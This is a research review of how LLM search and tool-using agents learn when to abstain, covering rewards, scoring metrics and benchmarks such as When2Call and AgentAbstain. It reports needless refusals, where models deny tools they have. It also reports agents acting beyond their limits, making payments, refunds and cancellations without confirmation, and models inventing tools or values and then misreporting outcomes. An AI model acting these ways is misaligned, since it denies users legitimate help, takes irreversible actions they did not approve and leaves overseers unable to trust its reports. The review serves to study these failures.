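Each reward sets a break-even probability of being right, above which an agent earns more on average by answering than by abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, answering earns p on average, where p is now the agent's current chance of being right. If abstaining always earns 0.5, the break-even probability is 50%. The 1, 0 and −1 scheme has the same break-even.

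For BAPO, the value of abstaining depends on the other rollouts. Suppose the other seven all attempt an answer, each with the same independent chance p of being right. Abstaining then earns 0.5 only if all seven fail, so the two choices are equal when

p = 0.5 × (1 − p)^7,

which gives p ≈ 15%. The figure rises if some of the other rollouts abstain, because a right answer is then less likely to cancel the reward. It is about 23% if only three of the other seven attempt an answer, and 50% if none does. Abstaining thus becomes more attractive as it becomes more common, which may be one reason BAPO has to hold the reward back early in training.

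In AWA-RL, a right answer earns exactly 1, so answering earns p on average, where p is the chance of a right answer. Without the batch correction, and if p has not changed since the initial measurement, answering and admitting ignorance earn the same average reward when p = 1 − p^γ. At γ = 0.2, this gives p ≈ 25%. The paper's argument incorrectly uses p^γ as the average reward for answering, which would make the break-even point far lower.

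The table adds the penalty c that would produce the same break-even under the scoring rule.

| Reward | Break-even | Equivalent penalty c |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0% | 0 |
| BAPO, other seven rollouts all answer | 15% | 0.18 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 25% | 0.33 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 38% | 0.62 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

By this measure, BAPO and the preferred setting of AWA-RL suit tasks where the harm from a wrong answer is a fifth to a third of the benefit from a right one. These tasks include a quiz or a first look at a topic, but not medical advice.

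These break-even figures are calculated from the rewards, and trained agents may behave differently. A fixed reward of 0.05 has a break-even of 5%, yet it led to constant refusal. After the cold start, the fixed reward of 0.2 produced more refusals than AWA-RL did at γ = 0.2, even though the fixed reward has the lower break-even. The calculation also leaves out part of AWA-RL's training signal, a separate score for citing the right passages.

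AWA-RL's measurements can also go out of date as the agent learns. If the agent was right 10% of the time at the start, abstaining has a base reward of 0.37 at γ = 0.2 throughout training, so it is still rewarded more than answering when the agent's success rate reaches 30%. BAPO avoids this by judging each question from its eight current rollouts, though these give only a rough estimate.

### Whether abstentions follow the evidence

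A search agent should abstain more often when the collection lacks the answer. Yang and colleagues trained their agent on pairs of searches, one with the needed passage and one without it. The agent earned a reward of 1 for abstaining when they had removed the passage and 0 when the passage was there. Neither BAPO nor AWA-RL was trained on such pairs.

The agent trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 37.6% of questions with the passage removed and 27.8% with it in place. That gap of about 10 points is hardly wider than for models without this training. The Llama-3.1-8B version distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0%. So even direct training on missing evidence restored abstentions more reliably than it directed them to the questions where evidence was missing.

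Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, tie the reward to the evidence in another way, dividing the work between a searcher and a writer. In training, a search counts as successful if a retrieved document contains the reference answer or if the writer's own answer matches it. The writer earns 1 for answering correctly after a successful search and 1 for abstaining after an unsuccessful one. A correct answer from memory therefore earns 1 even if no retrieved document contains it. The searcher earns 1 only if the search counts as successful and the writer chooses to answer, but the answer doesn't have to be correct.

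This reward also tended to encourage refusal, because abstaining on poor evidence is easier to learn than answering from difficult evidence. Park and colleagues countered this by adding irrelevant documents to some of the texts that contained the answer. Without these examples, the writer declined more questions it should have answered, and average accuracy fell by 2.6 points even when the researchers switched abstention off for the test. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar problem in RAG, where a model trained only on irrelevant passages did not learn to look for a useful one.

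Yang and colleagues also tested the released AWA-RL agent on questions whose answers they had removed, and it never abstained. The test was not quite fair, because it allowed only four searches, whereas Zhang and colleagues had allowed up to 20 turns with the search engine. In 60% of attempts, the agent used all four searches and tried to make a fifth. But with eight searches it still abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions. The released version may have used one of the settings that lead to fewer abstentions, or its abstentions may depend on having the same prompt, number of searches and number of passages per search as in training.

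Such dependence would matter whenever a developer replaces the search engine. An agent that has learned to decline a kind of question because a 2018 copy of Wikipedia rarely answers it might keep declining it after gaining access to the live web. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this, as both used only the 2018 copy. Every test question also had a reference answer, so the results don't show how the agents treat questions that nobody can answer.

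Both studies also used small models. Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues tested only the 7B version. A stronger model would have fewer groups of rollouts with no right answer, which should reduce the risk of collapse but also leave fewer examples for learning to abstain. Both methods fix the agent's caution during training, so a developer who wants a more cautious agent has to train another one. Rewards for accurate confidence, by contrast, aim to let an operator change the threshold after training.

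## 2025 to 2026: measuring what a model can answer with its tools

Testers need to know which questions a model can answer with its tools before they can count needless refusals and false answers. Closed-book labels record only what the model can answer without tools, so a search agent that looks up last night's football score and reports it correctly counts as overconfident. The labels also don't account for search results that mislead the model.

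Labels based only on what the tool returns also fail. After Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answers from the searchable collection, Claude Opus 5.5 could still give about two-fifths of them from memory, while Qwen3-8B could give hardly any. A label therefore has to be specific to one model, one tool and the state of that tool.

### The same questions under four conditions

A fair test would put the same questions to the same model in four conditions:

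- with no tool
- with a working tool
- with an unhelpful tool, which returns text on the right subject that lacks the answer
- with a failed tool, which returns an error or nothing usable

In each condition, the testers would first tell the model to answer every question, because a refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly. They would sample several attempts at each question and label it "should answer" if the share of right answers was above the break-even probability. Then they would run the questions again with abstention allowed and compare the model's choices with the labels.

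The table shows invented chances of a right answer for four questions.

| Question | No tool | Working tool | Unhelpful tool | Failed tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 98% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Birthplace of a fairly well-known chemist | 70% | 90% | 35% | 65% |
| Yesterday's closing price of a share | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Next month's lottery numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At c = 1, the model should always name the capital and never give lottery numbers, so those two questions are little use for testing how it adapts. It should give the share price only with a working tool, and the birthplace in every condition except the unhelpful one. A model that had only become more willing to answer would answer both of these in every condition. The no-tool column also shows when the model would have done better to ignore an unhelpful page.

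Chandradevan and colleagues came close to this design, since their main results cover all three conditions with a tool. The hardest part was making the tool reliably unhelpful, because other articles often repeat a fact after the main article is removed. They kept a question only if none of the 50 best remaining passages contained its answer, and a filter removed any later passage that did. The filter removed passages in 27% of searches, most often for the Claude models, which tended to search for their own guess at the answer.

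Only 257 of 2,837 candidate questions from Natural Questions passed all the checks. Those 257 probably concern less widely reported facts than the original set, so a model may abstain on them at a different rate than on ordinary questions.

The failed-tool condition needs to be divided further, because a single average would depend mostly on which failures the testers included. The model that Sethi and colleagues tested never misreported an explicit error but often misreported a hidden value. Its rates for other failures that came with a message of success were in between: 23% for corrupted values, 8% for empty results and 3.5% for results that were cut short.

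The timing of tool failures also matters. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that kept searching after useless results, and included tools that recovered after one, two or three failures and one that began failing at the third result. If every failure had been permanent, an agent that gave up after one bad result would have looked ideal.

### How many attempts, and how many must be right

The labels also depend on how many attempts the testers sample and how many must be right. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models without tools to abstain on mathematics and commonsense questions. They sampled 16 attempts at each question and counted it as within the model's boundary if at least one was right. They call this boundary "empirical" and "policy-relative" because it is an estimate for the current model and sampling settings. The model's weights may still contain the answer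 to a question outside the boundary.

If each attempt is independently right with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. When none of them is right, the 95% upper limit on p is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

This gives 31% for 8 attempts, 17% for 16, 9% for 32 and 4.6% for 64.

Besides making the one-right rule more accurate, extra attempts move its boundary, because a model with a small chance of success will eventually get one right. The table compares the chance that this rule labels a question "should answer" with the chance under a rule that requires more than half the attempts to be right.

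| Chance of a right answer | One right of 8 | One right of 16 | One right of 64 | Over half of 8 | Over half of 16 | Over half of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 40% | 98% | about 100% | about 100% | 17% | 14% | 4% |
| 60% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | 59% | 72% | 93% |

With 64 attempts, the one-right rule almost always labels a question as one the model should answer, even if the model gets it right only one time in twenty. That label makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is close to zero. Under the other rule, the boundary stays at 50%, the break-even probability for c = 1, and more attempts only reduce mislabelling. For another penalty, the testers would replace "half" with c/(1 + c).

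The number of attempts needed depends on the penalty. At c = 1, eight failures in a row are enough to show that the model should decline, since its chance of answering correctly is almost certainly below 31%. At c = 9, the model needs a 90% chance, and testers would need to see 29 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that it meets that threshold. They could save effort by sampling a few attempts at every question and adding more only where the result is close to break-even.

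Huang and colleagues checked their trained 7B model's abstentions against 64 attempts at each question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 83% of its abstentions were on questions with no correct attempts, and it declined 71% of all such questions. On MATH, a harder set, the figures were 78% and 66%. The remaining abstentions may be more reasonable than these figures suggest, because a question solved even once in 64 attempts counts as one the model should have answered.

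The same caution applies to BAPO, which uses the one-right rule with eight attempts. Zhang and colleagues recorded success rates for AWA-RL that are closer to the labels a break-even rule needs, but those rates would no longer be accurate if the search engine or the number of searches allowed changed.

### What the composite scores reward

Once the replies are in, many studies combine accuracy and abstention into one number. Let A be accuracy and r the abstention rate, so that precision is A/(1 − r). The reliability score that Liu and colleagues used for BAPO weights precision by the share of questions answered and accuracy by the share declined:

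reliability = (1 − r) × A/(1 − r) + r × A = **A(1 + r)**.

RA-F1, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with AWA-RL, is the harmonic mean of precision P and accuracy:

RA-F1 = 2PA / (P + A) = **2A / (2 − r)**.

Neither formula mentions a penalty for wrong answers, but each implies one. Suppose a model declines one more question out of N, and had a chance p of getting it right. On average, A falls by p/N and r rises by 1/N. For large N, the scores change by about

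- reliability: [A − p(1 + r)] / N
- RA-F1: 2[A − p(2 − r)] / [N(2 − r)²]

Declining therefore raises reliability when p < A/(1 + r) and RA-F1 when p < A/(2 − r). BAPO's 7B agent had A = 0.58 and r ≈ 0.129 on HotpotQA. With those values, declining a question raises the agent's reliability score if its chance of answering correctly is below about 51%, but raises its RA-F1 only if that chance is below about 31%. These are the break-even probabilities for wrong-answer penalties of about 1.06 and 0.45.

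Both thresholds change with the model's own accuracy. Suppose two models never abstain, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 20%. To raise its reliability score, the stronger model should start declining questions on which its chance of being right is below 90%, and the weaker one only those below 20%. Yet a wrong answer does the user the same harm whichever model gives it. The threshold for RA-F1 is always half the score, so it never exceeds 50%. Declining a question that the model would probably get right therefore never raises its RA-F1, however harmful a mistake would be.

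The next table shows how three policies score on 100 questions, using the earlier example of a model that gains a search engine. The adapted policy still makes some mistakes, as a real one would.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Refused | Precision | Reliability | RA-F1 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old refusals kept | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% | 0.61 | 0.54 | 36 | 20 |
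| Never refusing | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50 | −150 |
| Adapted | 70 | 8 | 22 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 62 | −2 |

The old refusals score higher on precision, although they waste most of the benefit of search. The adapted policy ranks first on both composites, which is correct at c = 1, where one wrong answer cancels one right answer. But once c exceeds about 5.3, its six extra wrong answers outweigh its 32 extra right ones, and neither composite can reflect that.

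The choice of composite score can also decide which version of a model looks best. Among the AWA-RL agents that had a cold start, the bold setting of γ = 0.2 does best on RA-F1, but the most cautious setting (γ = 1) does best on the reliability score, calculated from the same results, by 0.633 to 0.631. Publishing the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined avoids this problem, since readers can then apply their own penalty.

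### The Refusal Index

A model can change its score on these composites just by declining more or fewer questions, without getting better at choosing which to decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Refusal Index, which is meant to be independent of how often a model refuses. It is the rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that a model declines and the probability that it would be wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

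A normal test records one reply per question, so it can't measure either probability. The researchers therefore test in two passes. The model may decline questions in the first pass, and in the second they repeat the declined questions and tell it to answer. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it and whether its answer was right.

To get a correlation from four counts, they assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline and one for its tendency to be wrong. These scores follow a joint normal distribution, and the model declines, or is wrong, when the relevant score passes a cut-off. The researchers find the correlation ρ between the scores that best fits the counts, then convert it to a rank correlation:

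Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

They tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of the index averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 19% for precision and 22% for SimpleQA's F-score, which has the same formula as RA-F1. Of 16 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest index (0.52), and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest (0.12).

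The index ranked models less consistently across kinds of test than the F-score did. Over eight settings, its agreement score was 0.47, compared with 0.90 for the F-score, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the F-score's consistency came from accuracy and refusal rates. After the researchers removed the effects of both, the index had the higher agreement score, 0.49 compared with 0.39. The index needs about 25% more questions than precision or the F-score to give a similarly stable result.

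The Refusal Index doesn't depend on the refusal rate, which is a drawback when a model gains a tool. In the example above, 37 of the 60 old refusals are needless, yet the model that keeps them has an index of about 0.66, higher than any of the 16 real models scored on SimpleQA. The adapted policy scores about 0.85 if it could have answered 5 of the 22 questions it declined. The index ranks the two policies correctly, but a score of 0.66 doesn't show that the model declines far too often. Testers would also have to report the rate of needless refusals.

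Pan and colleagues gave five models passages to read, but did not test search agents. The average index was 0.48 on questions about Wikipedia facts asked without passages, 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer and 0.24 when passages contradicted each other. This suggests that unhelpful text makes refusals less well targeted. The comparison is rough, though, because the questions with missing or contradictory evidence had no reference answers, so the researchers had to mix them with an equal number of ordinary questions to compute the index.

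On the second pass, a search agent told that it must answer may search again and find a page it missed the first time. The second pass would then measure its chance of being right with different evidence than it had when it declined. Testers could avoid this by replaying the original search results and blocking new searches. In the failed-tool condition, a small model may get nearly every question wrong, which leaves too little variation for a useful correlation.

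### Recognising an abstention

All these measures depend on deciding which replies are abstentions. This is easy if the model uses a fixed phrase. Huang and colleagues found that 97% of their trained model's abstentions were exactly "I don't know". Only 1.65% of its outputs contradicted themselves or broke the required format, and three ways of scoring these outputs changed the main results by less than a point. Models only prompted to abstain vary their wording more, so researchers often use another language model to judge their replies.

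Some such judges miss abstentions, and others report too many. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 89% of replies. It was right 96% of the time when it called a reply an abstention, but it found only 77% of the abstentions. The detector in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) labelled 43 of 100 replies as abstentions, while most of the human annotators did so for only 33. Many of its errors were replies that discussed missing information at length and then gave a definite answer.

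Abstentions also seem harder to recognise than safety refusals. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), automatic labels matched human ones on 89% of replies for abstention and 95% for safety refusals. The abstention judge missed some replies that only denied a false premise, and counted some direct answers as abstentions. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall abstention rate was 44%, against 46% from the human labels. An average can therefore be accurate even when some of the individual labels are wrong, which is a problem for a four-condition test because it compares labels question by question.

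When a model has tools, a judge may also need to know what those tools can do. The reply "I am not able to access account balances" is false if the model has a tool for that and the tool has just returned garbled data, but a judge that sees only the reply could take it for an honest abstention. Sethi and colleagues therefore gave their judge the tool's description and output as well as the reply. The judge agreed with a human on 94% of the relevant replies, though the whole sample contained only 30.

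A judge's errors can hide much of a change in behaviour. If the judge recognises a share R of real abstentions and a share S of real answers, then

measured rate = r × R + (1 − r) × (1 − S).

The detector that over-counted had R = 0.909 and S = 0.806. If a model's true abstention rate fell from 33% to 5% after it gained search, this detector would report a fall from 43% to 23%. Testers who know R and S can recover the true rate:

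r = (measured rate + S − 1) / (R + S − 1).

But R and S may change along with the tools. A search agent's replies quote sources and describe what it failed to find, which makes them resemble the hedged answers that misled this detector. Testers would therefore need to check a sample of replies from each of the four conditions by hand.

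## 2025 to 2026: models deny tools they have and invent tools they lack

A model needs accurate information about its tools to judge whether it can fulfill a request. Developers usually list the tools in the system prompt, with each one's name, description and arguments. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The list differs between products, so this part of the knowledge boundary changes with each deployment even though the weights stay the same. A model that denies having a listed tool will refuse requests needlessly. If it invents a tool or a tool's result, it will probably give a false answer.

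### Four ways to respond

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, sort a model's possible responses into four kinds:

- call a suitable tool
- ask the user for a detail that the tool needs
- reply that none of the tools can do the job
- answer directly, without a tool

The test includes only questions that need live information, a database or a specialised tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. In ordinary use, answering directly can be the best choice, as it often was for GPT-5.5 when searching made its answers worse.

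The researchers started from questions in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models write tool calls correctly. They kept each original question, for which a tool call is correct, and had a language model write up to two variants. One leaves out a required detail, and the other asks for something related that the tools cannot provide, such as grades when the only tool searches student records.

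This gave 3,652 questions. For open models, Ross and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to four prepared replies, one of each kind. The table shows how often the right kind received the highest probability, calculated from the published counts. The last three rows are versions of one NVIDIA model that the researchers trained themselves.

| Model | Called when a tool fitted | Asked when a detail was missing | Declined when no tool fitted |
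|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 64% | 4% |
| xLAM 7B | 58% | 60% | 13% |
| Minitron 8B, ordinary tool training | 97% | 27% | 17% |
| Minitron 8B, with When2Call examples | 88% | 71% | 40% |
| Minitron 8B, with When2Call preferences | 77% | 64% | 66% |

The first three models almost never declined, but they failed in different ways. When no tool fitted, Llama called one anyway on 80% of questions. Qwen called one on 37% and asked for more details on 46%, although none would have helped.

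In a test of 300 questions with free-form replies, GPT-4o chose the right kind of response 61% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 64%. When the prompt listed no tools, GPT-4o still called one 26% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 22%, but this result comes from only 18 questions.

### What teaching a model to decline costs

Ross and colleagues blame public training data, which contains many examples of calling a listed tool and few of declining to call one. They tried adding correct responses of each kind to the fine-tuning data. They also tried preference training on pairs that contrast the right response with one of the three wrong ones. To keep the model calling tools, they used half of the preference data to contrast correct calls with damaged versions of the same calls.

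Preference training reduced how often the 8B model invented tools, from 19% to 1.2% of the questions that came with no tools. The share of correct calls on BFCL hardly changed (62.5% compared with 62.2%). The researchers conclude that this training balances the two pressures well.

Their own test shows a larger downside. Preference training produced 632 more correct refusals than ordinary tool training, but 269 fewer correct calls. The model declined in 138 cases where a tool fitted, up from 7. If correct refusals and correct calls count equally, preference training helps overall only when more than about 30% of requests that include all the necessary details have no fitting tool. The true downside may be smaller, because the trained models did better when they wrote their own replies than when they ranked prepared ones.

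### Stronger reasoning, more invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model to reason makes it invent more tools. They wrote requests for 296 tools, then withheld the tool each request needed. Depending on the condition, the model had either no tools or a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model judged the replies, counting both invented tools and direct answers as hallucinations. For example, when the request named a tool for finding restaurant addresses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

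The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require several tool calls. One version reasoned in writing before each call and another did not. The table also includes two attempts to repair the reasoning version. The last column shows the average reward on ordinary tool tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
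|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is most closely associated with the increase. But the version trained without reasoning also learned much less about using tools, so the difference may partly reflect how much training had changed each model. The artificial tasks always came with the tools needed to solve them, so training never rewarded declining. A model that learned these tasks well would also have learned that a suitable tool always exists.

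Other evidence is harder to explain this way. Hallucinations also rose when the researchers trained the model only on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools. In every pair of existing models they compared, the reasoning version or mode hallucinated more, though some differences were small. Without tools, Qwen3-32B hallucinated on 5.1% of requests with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on. The standard version of Kimi K2, a very large open model, hallucinated on 1.0%, and the reasoning version on 4.4%.

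### A proposed mechanism

The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. They propose that reasoning training preserves the processing needed for the training task but disrupts the processing of tool requests as a side effect.

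A second comparison fits this less well. In the model trained on tool tasks, similarity in the early layers fell to about 0.86–0.88 both for tool requests and for mathematics problems, which its training never included. Training on tools therefore did not keep the processing of tool requests from changing. The size of the change also doesn't seem to predict how often a model invents tools, since this model did so almost every time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete causal explanation.

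They also tested whether the model's internal activity distinguished correct replies from hallucinated ones. A simple classifier was most accurate on the running total that each layer passes to the next, reaching about 14 points above chance in the later layers. On the outputs of individual components, it averaged only 2 to 4 points above chance. The researchers interpret this as many small differences adding up, which would make it hard to remove the fault by altering one component.

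The remedies had limited success. Telling the model not to use tools it lacked barely helped. Preference training removed more than a third of the hallucinations in the no-tool condition, but it also erased almost half of the gain in reward. The resulting model still used tools better than the original but invented them more often. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, though they tried only two remedies on one model. Ross and colleagues nearly eliminated invented tools in their 8B model without lowering its BFCL score for correct calls.

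### A refusal learned from public data

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found the opposite error by accident while studying AI office assistants. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to manage calendars, email and task lists. They trained it on about 6,000 examples of their own and 15,000 from public tool-use datasets. The model's success rate on tasks like those in training rose from 53% to 99%.

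On BFCL, however, the trained model answered 374 of 400 simple Python prompts without making a call. In 255 of these replies, it denied having the tool it had just been given. In most of the others, it worked out the answer in prose, which BFCL counts as a failure even if the answer is right. Before fine-tuning, the model had made a call on all 400 prompts.

The researchers traced the denials to the public data. About 780 of the conversations they had sampled from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic collection, less than 4% of the training examples, contained phrases such as "my current capabilities are limited to the tools listed". The model applied these stock statements far beyond the original cases, to almost any request for a calculation, as also happens with similar statements in ordinary chat data.

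Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 public conversations with refusal phrases, limited the number of examples that begin without a call, and dropped their own arithmetic task, whose examples answered in prose. The model again made a call on all 400 prompts. Its accuracy on the larger group of BFCL prompts that includes these 400, which had fallen from 88.0% to 31.4%, recovered to 84.8%. Because they made the three changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

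The filter also removed the examples that taught the model when to decline. The table shows how several versions handled the 240 BFCL prompts for which none of the offered tools is suitable. The last column counts irreversible actions, such as payments and refunds, that the model took without the user's confirmation in 547 tasks at a simulated online shop.

| Training data | No call, tool suitable (of 400) | No call, tool unsuitable (of 240) | Unconfirmed actions |
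|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 213 | 7 |
| Unfiltered | 374 | 230 | 37 |
| Filtered | 0 | 180 | 24 |
| Filtered, with refusals for absent tools | 0 | 180 | 42 |
| Filtered, with refusals for near misses | 0 | 215 | 64 |

The unfiltered version looks best in the third column only because it rarely made a call. BFCL counts any reply without a readable call as a correct refusal. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model that seldom wrote calls in the required format, therefore scored 100% on these prompts before any training.

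### Why most of the added examples did not help

Kovalenko and Redchych first tried penalising bad refusals. They trained the filtered model on pairs in which a tool call was right and a stock refusal was wrong, along with pairs for other mistakes. Depending on the training method, the model then declined 58% to 69% of the 240 unsuitable prompts, compared with 78% for a version that had the same extra training without the pairs. When they used the refusal pairs alone, it declined 36%. Every refusal pair favoured calling a tool, so the model learned to call tools more often but didn't learn to judge when a call was right.

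They also added examples of proper refusals, made by removing the tool that a task needed. The number of correct refusals stayed at 180, because these examples trained the model to refuse when the tool was missing, whereas BFCL always includes a tool with a plausible name. The filtered model called an internal rate of return calculator when asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest.

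Training on near misses taught the model when to decline. The researchers took public requests, removed the tools that came with them, and offered tools on a similar subject instead. They kept 1,500 cases in which the original model declined and used its replies as training targets. Correct refusals rose to 215, and tool-calling accuracy rose to 86.7%.

But this version also made payments and issued refunds without asking more often than any other. Its success rate on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the examples made the model distinguish more sharply between calling a tool and declining, but made it less likely to take the middle option of asking for confirmation.

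The same data changed smaller models' behaviour too much. Qwen3-1.7B declined 81% of the unsuitable prompts before training and 35% after training on the filtered data. When the training data included refusals for absent tools, Falcon3-3B almost stopped using the shop's tools, averaging 0.01 calls per task compared with 6.2 without them. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may overgeneralise less.

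### Real tools, invented details

*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes choosing a nonexistent or irrelevant tool from calling a real tool with undefined arguments or unfounded values. An invented value can be harder to notice because the call still runs normally.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes such a case in factory analysis software. When a user asked Qwen3-32B about defects at the bonding station, the model made up the station identifier "BOND-1", and the tool found no records for it. The model took the empty result to mean no failures had occurred and reported that quality at the station was excellent. In a controlled test of 72 calls, it invented 43% of the identifiers.

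Software outside the model can catch some of these errors. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a check that rejects any call that names an unregistered tool or passes arguments the tool does not declare. The check needs no training and would stop a model from running an invented tool. It would not have stopped the call about BOND-1, because the tool existed and accepted any text as an identifier. It also would not stop a model from using a mortgage calculator for compound interest.

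Many errors don't involve the tools themselves. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 9,595 calls in which coding agents had relied on something that did not exist, and more than 85% concerned files or names in Python code. When an agent recovered, it typically took three steps and about 22,400 tokens to make a well-founded attempt. In 30% of cases, the agent never tried again.

### Stopping before or during a task

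AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests newer models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that an agent should carry out and one that it should decline. It has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, and a model scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right. A model that always acts or always declines therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

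The reason to decline is visible from the start in five of the eight categories, including a lack of suitable tools, and emerges only during the task in the other three. A failed tool is a reason to decline only if no other tool can do the job. For example, if the tool for forwarding email is broken, the agent should copy the message into a new email instead of declining.

The table shows five of the 17 models. The "declined" columns cover only pairs in which the model completed the ordinary task, so they separate restraint from general skill. Each category has only 30–39 pairs.

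| Model | All categories: both right | No suitable tool: both right | Declined | Failed tool: both right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 96.7% | 100% | 49.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 80.0% | 100% | 66.3% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 75.4% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 55.6% | 57.2% | 41.1% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 47.7% | 75.2% | 33.0% | 56.2% |

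Of the eight categories, models did best when they lacked a suitable tool, with an average score of 67%. When2Call's results were much worse, partly because its models were older and partly because it deliberately offers tools that nearly fit. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every time it lacked a suitable tool, but only 60% of the time when a tool failed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the newest models in the test, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

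Overall, the models correctly handled 81% of the ordinary tasks and 59% of those they should have declined. In the three categories where the reason to decline emerges during the task, 74% of the failures came after the problem had appeared in a tool result. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in search agents that judged their results useless but kept searching.

Some failures leave the user worse off than a wrong answer would. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight and only then noticed the contradiction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made a $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. In 2.6% of the tasks the agent should have declined, it took the critical action and then replied as if it hadn't. In another 18%, it stopped without telling the user that anything was wrong, which the benchmark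 also counts as a failure.

The penalty for a mistake is higher when an action cannot be undone, so under the break-even rule a model should require more certainty before sending money than before looking up a balance. But on tasks they should have declined, the 17 models effectively refused about as often when the task would change something (63%) as when it only involved retrieving information (62%).

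### Instructions about missing tools

Developers' published prompts do not always cover these cases. Alibaba's recommended system prompt for Qwen 2.5, which Ross and colleagues reproduce, begins its section on tools with "You may call one or more functions to assist with the user query." It then lists the functions and the call format but gives no guidance for when none of the functions fits. For models without a recommended prompt, Ross and colleagues wrote one that included "Only use a tool if it directly answers the user's question." With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B still chose a tool call on 67% of the questions that came with no tools.

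Instructions worked better in AgentAbstain. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling agents to check that a request was clear, consistent and achievable with the available tools, and to refuse or ask if it was not. They also told agents never to guess missing details or substitute another tool for a required one. Gemini 3 Flash then got 63% of pairs right, up from 40%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 58%, up from 37%. They wrote the paragraph with the benchmark's categories in mind, so a developer who cannot anticipate the problems might gain less.

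To check whether the agents had become more discerning or only more cautious, they used a measure from signal detection theory. Let h be the share of tasks a model rightly declines and f the share it wrongly declines. Then

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Declining more of everything raises h and f together and can leave d′ unchanged. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of task better.

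With the added paragraph of instructions, Gemini 3 Flash's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 1.32 to 1.80, meaning both models got better at telling when to decline. Both also became more cautious, and Gemini wrongly declined 11.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 5.4%. The same instructions made Claude Opus 4.7, which had no general tendency to act when it should decline, too cautious. A developer would therefore have to test such a paragraph on each model before relying on it.

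## 2026: abstaining when the answer depends on stored memory

An assistant with a memory can look up what a user told it weeks earlier, so the questions it can answer differ from one user to the next, even if the weights and tools are the same. The user may be the only source for a private fact, whereas a search engine can often find a public one.

### Why an empty result is ambiguous

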